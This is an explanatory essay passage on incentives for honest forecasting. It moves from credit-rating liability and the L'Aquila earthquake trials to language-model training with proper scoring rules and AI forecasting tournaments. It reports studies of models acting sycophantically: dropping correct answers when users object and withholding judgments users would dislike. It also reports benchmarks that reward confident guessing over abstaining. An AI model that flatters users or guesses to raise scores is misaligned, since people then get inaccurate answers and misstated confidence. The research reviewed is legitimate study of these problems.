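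Downgrades also moved prices less after the act. The average fall in a bond's price shrank from 1.02 percent to 0.65 percent. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46 percent to 1.25 percent, though the evidence for that change is weaker. The bond market's reaction to upgrades stayed the same. Investors apparently gave less weight to bad news from agencies that had a legal reason to deliver it.

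The figures on false warnings depend on statistical adjustment. Without it, the proportion of false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 percent, because companies were recovering from the recession. Even a perfectly calibrated agency would issue mostly false warnings under the definition used, since most speculative-grade companies survive any given year. The measure also rises whenever agencies rate more companies as speculative, so it can't show whether they became worse at telling weak companies from strong ones. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so the act had no missed defaults to reduce among those bonds. The weaker price reactions are better evidence that ratings became less informative.

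Dimitrov and colleagues found that the changes were concentrated in industries where Fitch had a small market share and the two dominant agencies had the most valuable reputations to protect. In the quarter of the sample with the lowest Fitch share, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold, compared with 1.35-fold elsewhere. Ratings in low-Fitch industries had not changed in the same way around the 2001 recession. Both findings make the later recession a less likely explanation for the changes.

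Dodd-Frank also ended an exemption that had let companies give the agencies bad news in confidence, which may explain some of the weaker reactions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit* (2017) reports that downgrades became less timely as companies disclosed less. A late downgrade would move prices less even if the agency had no fear of lawsuits. But this doesn't explain the lower ratings, since an agency that hears less bad news should rate companies higher.

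Other research is mixed. *The impact of the Dodd Frank act on the informational content* found that Fitch's ratings, too, had less effect after the act on the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. But *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades. Liability therefore did not push every rating down. However, states rarely default, so an agency risks little by rating them generously, and higher ratings are not necessarily more accurate.

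Cautious ratings can hurt the companies that receive them. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) reports that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the act than similar companies without ratings. This evidence does not show whether liability improved the ratings that had failed worst, those of securitized debt. Dimitrov and colleagues left out that debt because its market had changed too much after 2008 for a fair comparison.

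### Reassurance before an earthquake

From December 2008, small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, in central Italy. Crispi (2018) counts about fifty in January, at least sixty in February and more than a hundred in March in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, a legal analysis of what followed. Giampaolo Giuliani, who based his predictions on radon gas, was warning of a strong shock, and many residents were frightened. On 30 March, an earthquake reached magnitude 4.1, and the regional civil protection office announced the same day that it expected no further shocks.

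Public alarm was officials' immediate problem when the national Civil Protection Department called a meeting in L'Aquila for 31 March with members of the Major Risks Commission, the state's scientific advisory body. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a regional official in an intercepted telephone call that he wanted to silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries.

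Shortly before the meeting, the department's deputy technical head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that the shocks were normal for the area, that there was no danger and that he did not expect them to get stronger. He did not correct this at the press conference afterwards, and local and national media repeated it.

Two more shocks hit L'Aquila, one late on 5 April and one after midnight, neither stronger than the one on 30 March. At 3:32 a.m., a magnitude 6.3 earthquake destroyed much of the city and killed 309 people. The prosecution argued that families in the area traditionally left the house after a strong shock in case a worse one followed, and that some of the victims had stayed indoors that night because De Bernardinis had reassured them.

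### What the courts punished

The judgment of the Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012), the trial court, names seven defendants: De Bernardinis and six other experts who had attended the meeting. The charges were negligent manslaughter and negligent injury, and on 22 October 2012 the court sentenced each of them to six years in prison. In 940 pages of written reasons, the judge called their statements about the risk "approximate, generic and ineffective", according to Blitz Quotidiano.

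On 10 November 2014, the appeal court acquitted the six experts. It found, among other things, that the meeting did not legally qualify as a session of the Commission. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to two years. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, confirmed both decisions in November 2015. It filed its reasons on 24 March 2016 (Cavallo, 2016). The news agency AGI (2016) reported that a court had also cleared Bertolaso.

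The courts in the L'Aquila case had to decide whether a reassuring statement could cause a death. Failure to predict the earthquake was not the issue, though newspapers often described the case that way. The defence argued that the residents had chosen freely to stay indoors and that their choice broke the chain of causation. The Court of Cassation disagreed. As Crispi explains, it held that a statement can count as a cause if a well-founded generalisation about human behaviour supports the link and evidence, not mere presumption, confirms it in the particular case.

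The judges therefore considered each victim separately, using testimony from people who had known them. They asked whether the victim had found the message reassuring, whether it was the deciding reason they stayed inside, and whether they would still have been outside at 3:32 if they had gone out. This is far more careful than blaming an adviser simply because the outcome was bad, and it gave the families someone to hold responsible for a false assurance.

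The consequences were still one-sided. If the shocks had died away, no court would have examined De Bernardinis's reasoning, however poor it was. In the forecasting tournament's terms, he faced process accountability only if a major earthquake followed. An official who wrongly tells people to leave their homes may face complaints about lost sleep and lost business, but is much less likely to go to prison.

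An official who has watched such a trial can protect himself by warning after every swarm of small shocks, or by saying nothing. Frequent warnings would put residents through many false alarms and might lead them to ignore later ones. Silence would leave them with rumours and amateur predictions. The final judgments leave officials a safer option. They can say that nobody can rule out a larger shock and that people should keep to their usual precautions, which gives no false assurance. Finding out whether Italian officials did this or became more guarded would require comparing their public statements before and after the trial.

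American intelligence analysts became more likely to report threats after critics accused them of missing the signs of the September 2001 attacks, then more likely to dismiss threats after critics accused them of seeing weapons in Iraq that were not there. Each round of blame pushed estimates away from the latest error. Barbara Mellers and Michael Horowitz compare this pattern to ping-pong in Good Authority, a political science publication, and argue that improvement is impossible under such a system.

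### Penalties in both directions

A small change to the Brier score shows how far one-sided blame can move a number. Suppose that understating the chance of an event that happens costs an official k times as much as the usual squared error, while overstating the chance of an event that doesn't happen costs the usual amount. If he believes the probability is p and reports r, his expected loss is

k × p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

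which is lowest at

r = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With k = 1, this is the ordinary Brier score, and he does best to report p. Suppose that after a swarm of small shocks he believes a destructive earthquake has one chance in 200. If k is 100, he does best to report about one in three. If superiors who dislike panic instead penalize false alarms 100 times as heavily as missed earthquakes, he does best to report about one in 20,000, although the seismic evidence is the same.

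The official has multiplied the odds by k, so a resident who knew k could recover the honest estimate. But nobody announces k, and it changes after every disaster. A rating or a yes-or-no warning is even harder to correct than a probability, because a low rating that an agency gave out of caution looks the same as one based on evidence.

A missed earthquake does far more harm than a needless night outdoors. As with the doctors treating possible pneumonia, that difference should lower the threshold for acting rather than increase the forecaster's penalty for a miss. If a missed earthquake is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless night outdoors, an honest estimate of one in 200 is enough to send people outside. Inflating it to one in three doesn't make them safer that night, and it makes it harder for them to judge how long to stay out or whether the danger has grown.

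Honest estimates serve the estimator's own interest only if errors in both directions are penalized in proportion to the accuracy lost, as they are under a proper scoring rule. The liability for credit ratings after 2008 and the prosecutions at L'Aquila mostly penalized optimism. In a winner-take-all contest, the penalty is not proportional, because a forecaster who narrowly misses first place loses as much as one who was wildly wrong.

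## Language models trained on approval and on resolved events

A developer training a language model can set the penalty for errors more freely than an employer or a legislature can. The model has no career to protect, and a computer can score its answers thousands of times a day. For several years, though, developers of chat models relied heavily on whether people liked the answers, and training on approval can reward an agreeable or confident estimate as much as an accurate one. More recently, researchers have scored models against actual outcomes, using the Brier score and other proper scoring rules.

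### How a reward changes a model

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely each possible next piece of text is. If someone asks whether the bridge will reopen by the first of June, the model builds an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random according to those probabilities. The same model may therefore answer "60 percent" one time and "80 percent" the next.

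In reinforcement learning, a training program collects several answers to a question and gives each a number, called the reward. For each weight in the model, it calculates whether a small increase would make an answer more or less likely, then adjusts the weights slightly so that answers with high rewards become more likely and answers with low rewards less likely. Each update changes the model very little, but after hundreds of updates on different questions, the model tends to produce the kinds of reasoning and numbers that received high rewards.

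This resembles feedback, because past results alter later estimates. It also resembles selection, because answers that score well become more common. Low-scoring answers lose influence, much as Ben lost influence over the prediction market's price without changing his beliefs. But all of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so an update from a question about a bridge can also change its answers about elections.

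The resemblance to a loss that someone bears is weaker. Engineers call the quantity that training reduces a "loss", but the model owns nothing to lose, and the reward is only a number in the calculation that adjusts the weights. A bonus for accuracy influences the engineer at the roads office because she expects and wants it. A reward changes a model without the model having to expect or want it.

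### Training on human approval

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Many developers then add preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

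The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second program, the reward model, learns to predict people's choices by giving each answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees with a guess the user mentioned, and raters choose that one 60 percent of the time. To fit their choices, the reward model must score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training commonly maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. The optimal solution multiplies the original model's odds of giving the agreeing answer by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 if β is 0.1. If the original model agreed half the time, the trained model would agree 98 percent of the time, although raters preferred agreement only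 60 percent of the time. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or side with their views sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, and how that reward affects the model's behaviour.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis in which human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Reward models show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of five reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. When a reward model would otherwise have favoured the right answer, the suggestion made it favour the wrong one in 12 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Editing the models' internal calculations to remove the bias had mixed results, cutting one rate from 36.5 to 16.0 percent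 and raising another from 75.6 to 88.7 percent.

Approval has a further weakness when the answer is a forecast, because raters judge it before anyone knows the outcome. A rater who compares "70 percent" with "95 percent" in April cannot know whether the bridge will open in June, so she can judge only the reasoning, the tone and how well the number fits her own expectation. For the model, this is like process accountability to an audience whose views are already known, and people in that position tend to conform to those views.

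### How often models give way

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a 2025 test called SycEval found sycophancy in 58.2 percent of cases across medical and mathematical questions. That figure includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 percent of cases, which is the better measure of harm. The paper also describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use such models again. Developers who choose models by user satisfaction may therefore select for sycophancy even without paying any raters.

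In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which models start to give in when a user disagrees. They tested 13 versions of small open models from five lineages. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer.

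Models with only pretraining mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version dropped them more often. Finished models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions where they had been least certain, and still dropped between 6 and 52 percent, depending on the model, on the fifth where they had been most certain. A reply that named a wrong answer had a stronger effect. Later versions switched to that answer in 61 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before they answered.

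Human ratings may not be the main cause. Yao and colleagues found the habit already present after supervised fine-tuning, and in one model family preference training reduced it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three open model families at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, somebody also thought the example answers used in fine-tuning were worth imitating, so people's approval may influence a model before anyone compares its answers.

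The two studies disagree about models that have only been pretrained. Yang and colleagues found that these models gave up 59 to 78 percent of their correct answers on SycEval's questions, more than they did after fine-tuning. But the objections in that study escalated from simple disagreement to arguments with citations, and a model that has only learned to continue text may treat a citation as evidence. Yao and colleagues' bare objection better tests whether a model yields without a reason, although they measured only which letter the model chose, without any written reasoning.

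Larger commercial models also adjust their stated judgments to their audience. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on accounts of personal conflicts and on users' opinions. All seven gave different judgments when answering the user directly than when evaluating the same material independently. Models that had independently judged a user's conduct wrong often left that judgment out of their reply.

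### How later training can spoil calibration

Pretraining scores a model much as a weather office might score a forecaster. It applies the log score to the probability the model gave to the text that came next, so the model scores best by giving each continuation its true probability.

The best-known evidence that later training can worsen this calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after RLHF. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also says that post-training improved the model's factuality, so answers can become more accurate while the probabilities behind them become less useful.

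The finding is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns an old model and the probabilities it gave to answer options, which may not match the percentage a current model writes when asked for a forecast. But the pattern still appears in the open models that Yao and colleagues tested. Finished versions typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the proportion they got right.

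*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, partly blames RLHF for rewarding confident answers whether or not they are correct. That is plausible, but a model could become overconfident even if every rater were infallible. Suppose that, on the information available, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and that training gives one point for a right answer. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

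0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, and its probability for A no longer reflects how often A is right. This is the improper linear score again, applied to the model's choice of answer.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A model can avoid a false answer by answering "I don't know", but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests discourage this. Hallucinations are plausible false statements, such as an invented birthday. Some are expected after pretraining because a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen from patterns in the text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues would expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20 percent of the birthdays it gives.

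Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers strictly right or wrong, and the tenth could give at most partial credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models, so they can unintentionally select for guessing.

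OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the preprint, compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on the remaining 52 percent. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors.

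Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and abstaining earns nothing. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint prints 2 in one place, but its own formula gives 3.) Answering at 60 percent confidence yields 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, an average loss of 0.6 points, so abstaining is better. At 80 percent confidence, the average gain is 0.2.

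With that penalty, o4-mini would have lost 201 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would have lost 56. This reverses their ranking, but a model that always abstained would have scored higher than both. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that four frontier models also scored below zero when the prompt stated penalties of 3 or 9 points.

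The mathematics shows that guessing raises scores on ordinary tests, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from developers' pursuit of those scores. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under the two marking schemes and compare them. The proposed penalty, with a single threshold, can also reveal only whether a model's confidence is above that threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 76 percent sure and one that is 99 percent sure should both answer.

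Varying the threshold solves this. In an equivalent version of the scheme, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, and the examiner draws t evenly from 0 to 1. Its average mark is then 1 − (1 − q)²/2 if its answer is right and (1 − q²)/2 if it is wrong. Both are equal to

½ × (1 + correctness − Brier score),

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The examiner could therefore skip the thresholds, ask for a confidence directly, and mark it by correctness minus the Brier score.

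### Rewarding correctness and honest confidence together

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to end each answer with a stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The expected reward is 0.36 when p is 60 percent and 0.64 when p is 80 percent, so the model is rewarded for finding an answer more likely to be right as well as for reporting its confidence accurately.

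Damani and colleagues show that the added scoring rule must be bounded, which excludes the log score. Under the log score, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and receive no penalty. An honest attempt would have a negative expected reward unless the model was at least about 65 percent sure, so on hard questions it would do best to give the deliberately wrong answer. Forecasts of a fixed yes-or-no event avoid this problem because the model cannot choose an easier event to be scored on.

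Their main task required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed, so that a reader could not always be sure of the answer. They measured calibration error as the average absolute gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, after sorting answers into ten bins by confidence. (The calibration error in the rain forecasts was a squared gap, so the numbers are not comparable.)

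After ordinary training on right and wrong answers, the model was right 63.0 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had assigned complete certainty to every answer. With the combined reward, it was right 62.1 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.03. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate program to estimate whether the ordinary model's answers were right, and its calibration error was 0.07. Good calibration therefore did not require changing the model that gave the answers, although the separate program increased the computation needed to run the system.

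### Using old news to ask about the future

Damani and colleagues studied training in which the right answer was available immediately. A forecast can be scored only after the event resolves, but a developer can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already resolved and hiding everything published after a chosen date. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label* with Qwen3-32B, an open model. They trained it on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, with the log score as the reward. All the training events resolved after the model's original training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

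Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later news to determine what had happened. The researchers discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence, but it may still have made mistakes. It was not given the forecasts, so a persuasive explanation could not influence it as it might influence a human rater.

On 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, a public forecasting website, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large but did not have this training, scored 0.211. The improvement is less remarkable because the model started out barely better than a constant forecast of 50 percent, which would have scored 0.25.

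### One update under the Brier reward

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, a later paper by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), compared five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards. Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the forecasting tournament, is a co-author. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with each rule. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. One question was whether the American government would suspend its tariffs on Indian imports by a certain date.

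For each training question, the model produced eight answers, each with its own reasoning and forecast. The program scored each forecast against the outcome and subtracted the group's average score to get the answer's "advantage". The update then made the text of answers with positive advantages more likely and the text of those with negative advantages less likely.

The table shows the Brier reward, which is the negative of the Brier score, for four forecasts. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. The last column gives the expected reward for an event whose true probability is 0.6.

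| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |

A single outcome always favours the most extreme forecast on the correct side. If the event happens, the update promotes 0.8 over 0.6, even if 0.6 was the better estimate. These updates balance out only over many similar questions, and the true probability then has the highest average advantage. A model therefore needs many outcomes to learn from, just as an employer needs many to judge a weather forecaster.

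Training can produce scored forecasts quickly. With 32 questions per update and 200 updates, the program would score about 51,000 forecasts. But the questions all came from about a year and a half of news, and many of their outcomes probably had common causes, such as the policies of one American president. They may therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

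### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

All five rewards improved the Brier score on the test questions, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. The Brier score here is on the single scale, and the calibration error is again an average absolute gap. The last column measures discrimination, which is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not, and random guessing would score 0.5.

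| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Events happened in 28.5 percent of the test questions, so a forecaster who always gave that probability would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The original model beat that score by 0.018. Training with the Brier reward more than doubled the margin, to 0.039, although the model became only slightly better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not.

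Equally proper scoring rules produced different forecasters because propriety determines only which report has the best expected score. When the probability is 0.3, two proper rules both score a report of 0.3 best, but they can differ in how much worse they score 0.1 than 0.2. This difference wouldn't matter for a model that always reported the true probability, but a real model still makes errors when training stops after a limited number of updates, and the rule influences which errors it corrects first.

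Suppose an event happens, and compare how much reward a forecast loses by being four percentage points lower at two places on the scale.

| Rule | Loss from 0.01 instead of 0.05 | Loss from 0.41 instead of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.61 | 0.09 |
| Brier | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Beta(8,8) | less than 0.000001 | 0.062 |

Unlike the log reward, Beta(8,8) changes very little with errors at the low end of the scale and is most sensitive to errors near 50 percent. Most of the events in these questions did not happen, so a good forecaster had to distinguish among low probabilities. This may explain why the model trained with Beta(8,8) was the worst calibrated of the five.

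Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias, less noise and more information. Bias means forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and noise means variation unrelated to the outcome. Less bias contributed most under both main rewards, lowering the original Brier score by about 6 percent. The Brier reward then added more information, while the log reward did more to reduce noise. Lower noise matters more to someone who acts on a single forecast, because averaging many forecasts can cancel much of the noise.

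The ranking of the two best rewards is uncertain, because the researchers trained each version only once for the main comparison and random variation in training can change the result. When they trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the order reversed, with average Brier scores of 0.1651 for log and 0.1662 for Brier. Average discrimination was identical. The log versions still had the lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, though the two sets of runs overlapped.

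The study also used only one base model and one set of questions, and it did not adjust the training settings for each rule. Three of its five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose software generated the questions, so they have an interest in showing that such training works. The improvement over the original model is well supported on these questions, but independent researchers would need to repeat it on other questions.

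### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

A model that is calibrated on its training task may not be calibrated on others. Damani and colleagues tested this with six sets of questions unlike those in training, covering general knowledge, science and mathematics. The model trained with the combined reward had an average calibration error of 0.21 on these sets, seven times its 0.03 on the training task. The original model's error was 0.40, and ordinary right-or-wrong training raised it to 0.46. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to the new questions, but a user who relied on the stated confidence would often be misled.

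The results for forecasts are more encouraging. In *Future-as-Label*, calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.060 on 500 test questions generated in the same way as the training questions, and from 0.218 to 0.104 on the 293 Metaculus questions, which were written by people. Small samples inflate these figures, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins would show an error of about 0.045 on the generated questions and 0.06 on the Metaculus questions. The trained model was therefore close to perfect calibration on the generated questions and further from it on the Metaculus questions. Like the training questions, the Metaculus questions were short-term and about public events, so they were a modest test of transfer.

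A harder test would be questions where events happen at a different rate than in training. In the later study, the rates were similar, at 27.0 percent of the training questions and 28.5 percent of the test questions. Much of the improvement came from correcting forecasts that were wrong on average, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did. That correction suits questions written in the same style, but it could make forecasts too low if a company asked mostly about events that usually happen, such as whether its regular suppliers would deliver on time. An organisation can check for this by scoring a few hundred of the model's forecasts on its own questions before relying on the model.

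Poor scores will not improve the model by themselves, because developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. Turtel and colleagues trained on past events and did not test a system that keeps learning from its forecasts in use. Suppose the shopkeeper asks a model with fixed weights about the bridge, gets a forecast of 80 percent, bets 500 dollars on it and loses. The model will give the next person who asks the same kind of answer, unless someone records the failure and a developer uses it to train a new version.

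## Forecasting models in public tournaments

Researchers can test whether a language model is accurate with nothing at stake by asking it about future events and publishing its scores beside those of good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, and Metaculus does it in several tournaments, including the Metaculus Cup, which both people and AI systems enter. In the second half of 2026, the best AI systems in these contests were about as accurate as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within months.

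### ForecastBench and the people of July 2024

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. A program generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of riots. The other half comes from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One such question was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. The two halves count equally. In the tournament version, developers may combine models, let them search the web or help them in any other way. Each market question in this version comes with a recent market price.

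Forecasters who answer different questions need a score that adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, the institute takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. If the market price is 0.7 and a forecaster gives 0.8, her adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 if the event happens and 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.15 if it does not. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model uses everyone's forecasts to estimate question difficulty and forecaster skill together.

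The human standard comes from superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, reports that 39 of them forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions and 521 of the dataset questions they forecast had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, ranked a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap in accuracy at least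 as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

These tests found no difference, but they don't show that there is none. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters. But Dominus gives adjusted scores of −0.022 for Cassi (95 percent interval −0.040 to −0.006) and −0.017 for the superforecasters (−0.035 to −0.002). The gap of 0.005 is small compared with intervals more than 0.03 wide. Still, the change since the previous year is large. In October 2025, the best model had an overall score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081.

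Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the earlier tournament research supports its point about teams. The institute found parity with the median forecast of people who answered once, under conditions that did not suit them.

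A greater weakness is that current systems have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered. On dataset questions, the comparison therefore relies on older models that shared questions with the superforecasters, then on newer models that shared questions with the older ones, and errors can accumulate at each step. On market questions, it assumes that beating the market was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. Dominus partly checked this assumption by adjusting for how uncertain the market was on each side's questions, which changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. A new round with superforecasters, which the institute planned for autumn 2026, would allow a direct comparison.

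### The same questions for people and bots

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems ("bots") the same questions. In the spring 2026 season, it compared ten "Pros", people chosen for their records on its site, with a team of ten bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. It picked the bots by their results on other questions, so lucky answers on these 99 could not get a bot onto the team. It also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

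For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

using the probabilities they gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 0.72 and the Pros 0.80, the bots score −10.5. The table shows the averages over six seasons.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
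|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the Pros did. A score of −1.3 means a probability about 1 percent lower. The summer result comes from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), and its interval in the table is calculated from the p-value he reports, 0.935. The Pros were still ahead, but their lead was far too small for the data to distinguish from zero.

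Parity also depends on choosing good bots. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros. Individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Questions in the summer of 2026 included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. Metaculus usually ranks entrants in such contests by peer score, which compares each forecaster with all the others over the whole time a question is open. Someone who reaches a good forecast early therefore scores higher than someone who reaches it on the last day.

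On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was under 150 hours. It beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million combined. The human participants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points.

The Cup is weaker evidence of parity than the contest with the Pros, because anyone may enter and the best human forecasters may not have entered. The prize was also small for months of work. A person with a job may stop updating a forecast that a bot can revise every day, and the peer score rewards continued updating. This is an advantage for someone who needs current forecasts, but it is little evidence of who judges better from the same information.

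The winning models had no stake in the results, but their developers did, because the bot makers in the separate spring tournament competed for $50,000 and the startups were looking for customers. A developer who sees a poor score can replace the model, change the prompt or buy better data. The results therefore show that an estimator can be accurate without bearing any loss itself, but not that accurate systems would have appeared if nobody had cared about the scores.

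### Leaked outcomes

Many earlier claims that models matched human forecasters came from backtests, in which researchers ask models to forecast past events and hide later news from them. Turtel and colleagues did the same in training. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the outcome can still leak to the model.

When researchers test a model on past events, their choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks a model to forecast, as if from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set had this flaw, as did at least 10 percent in another.

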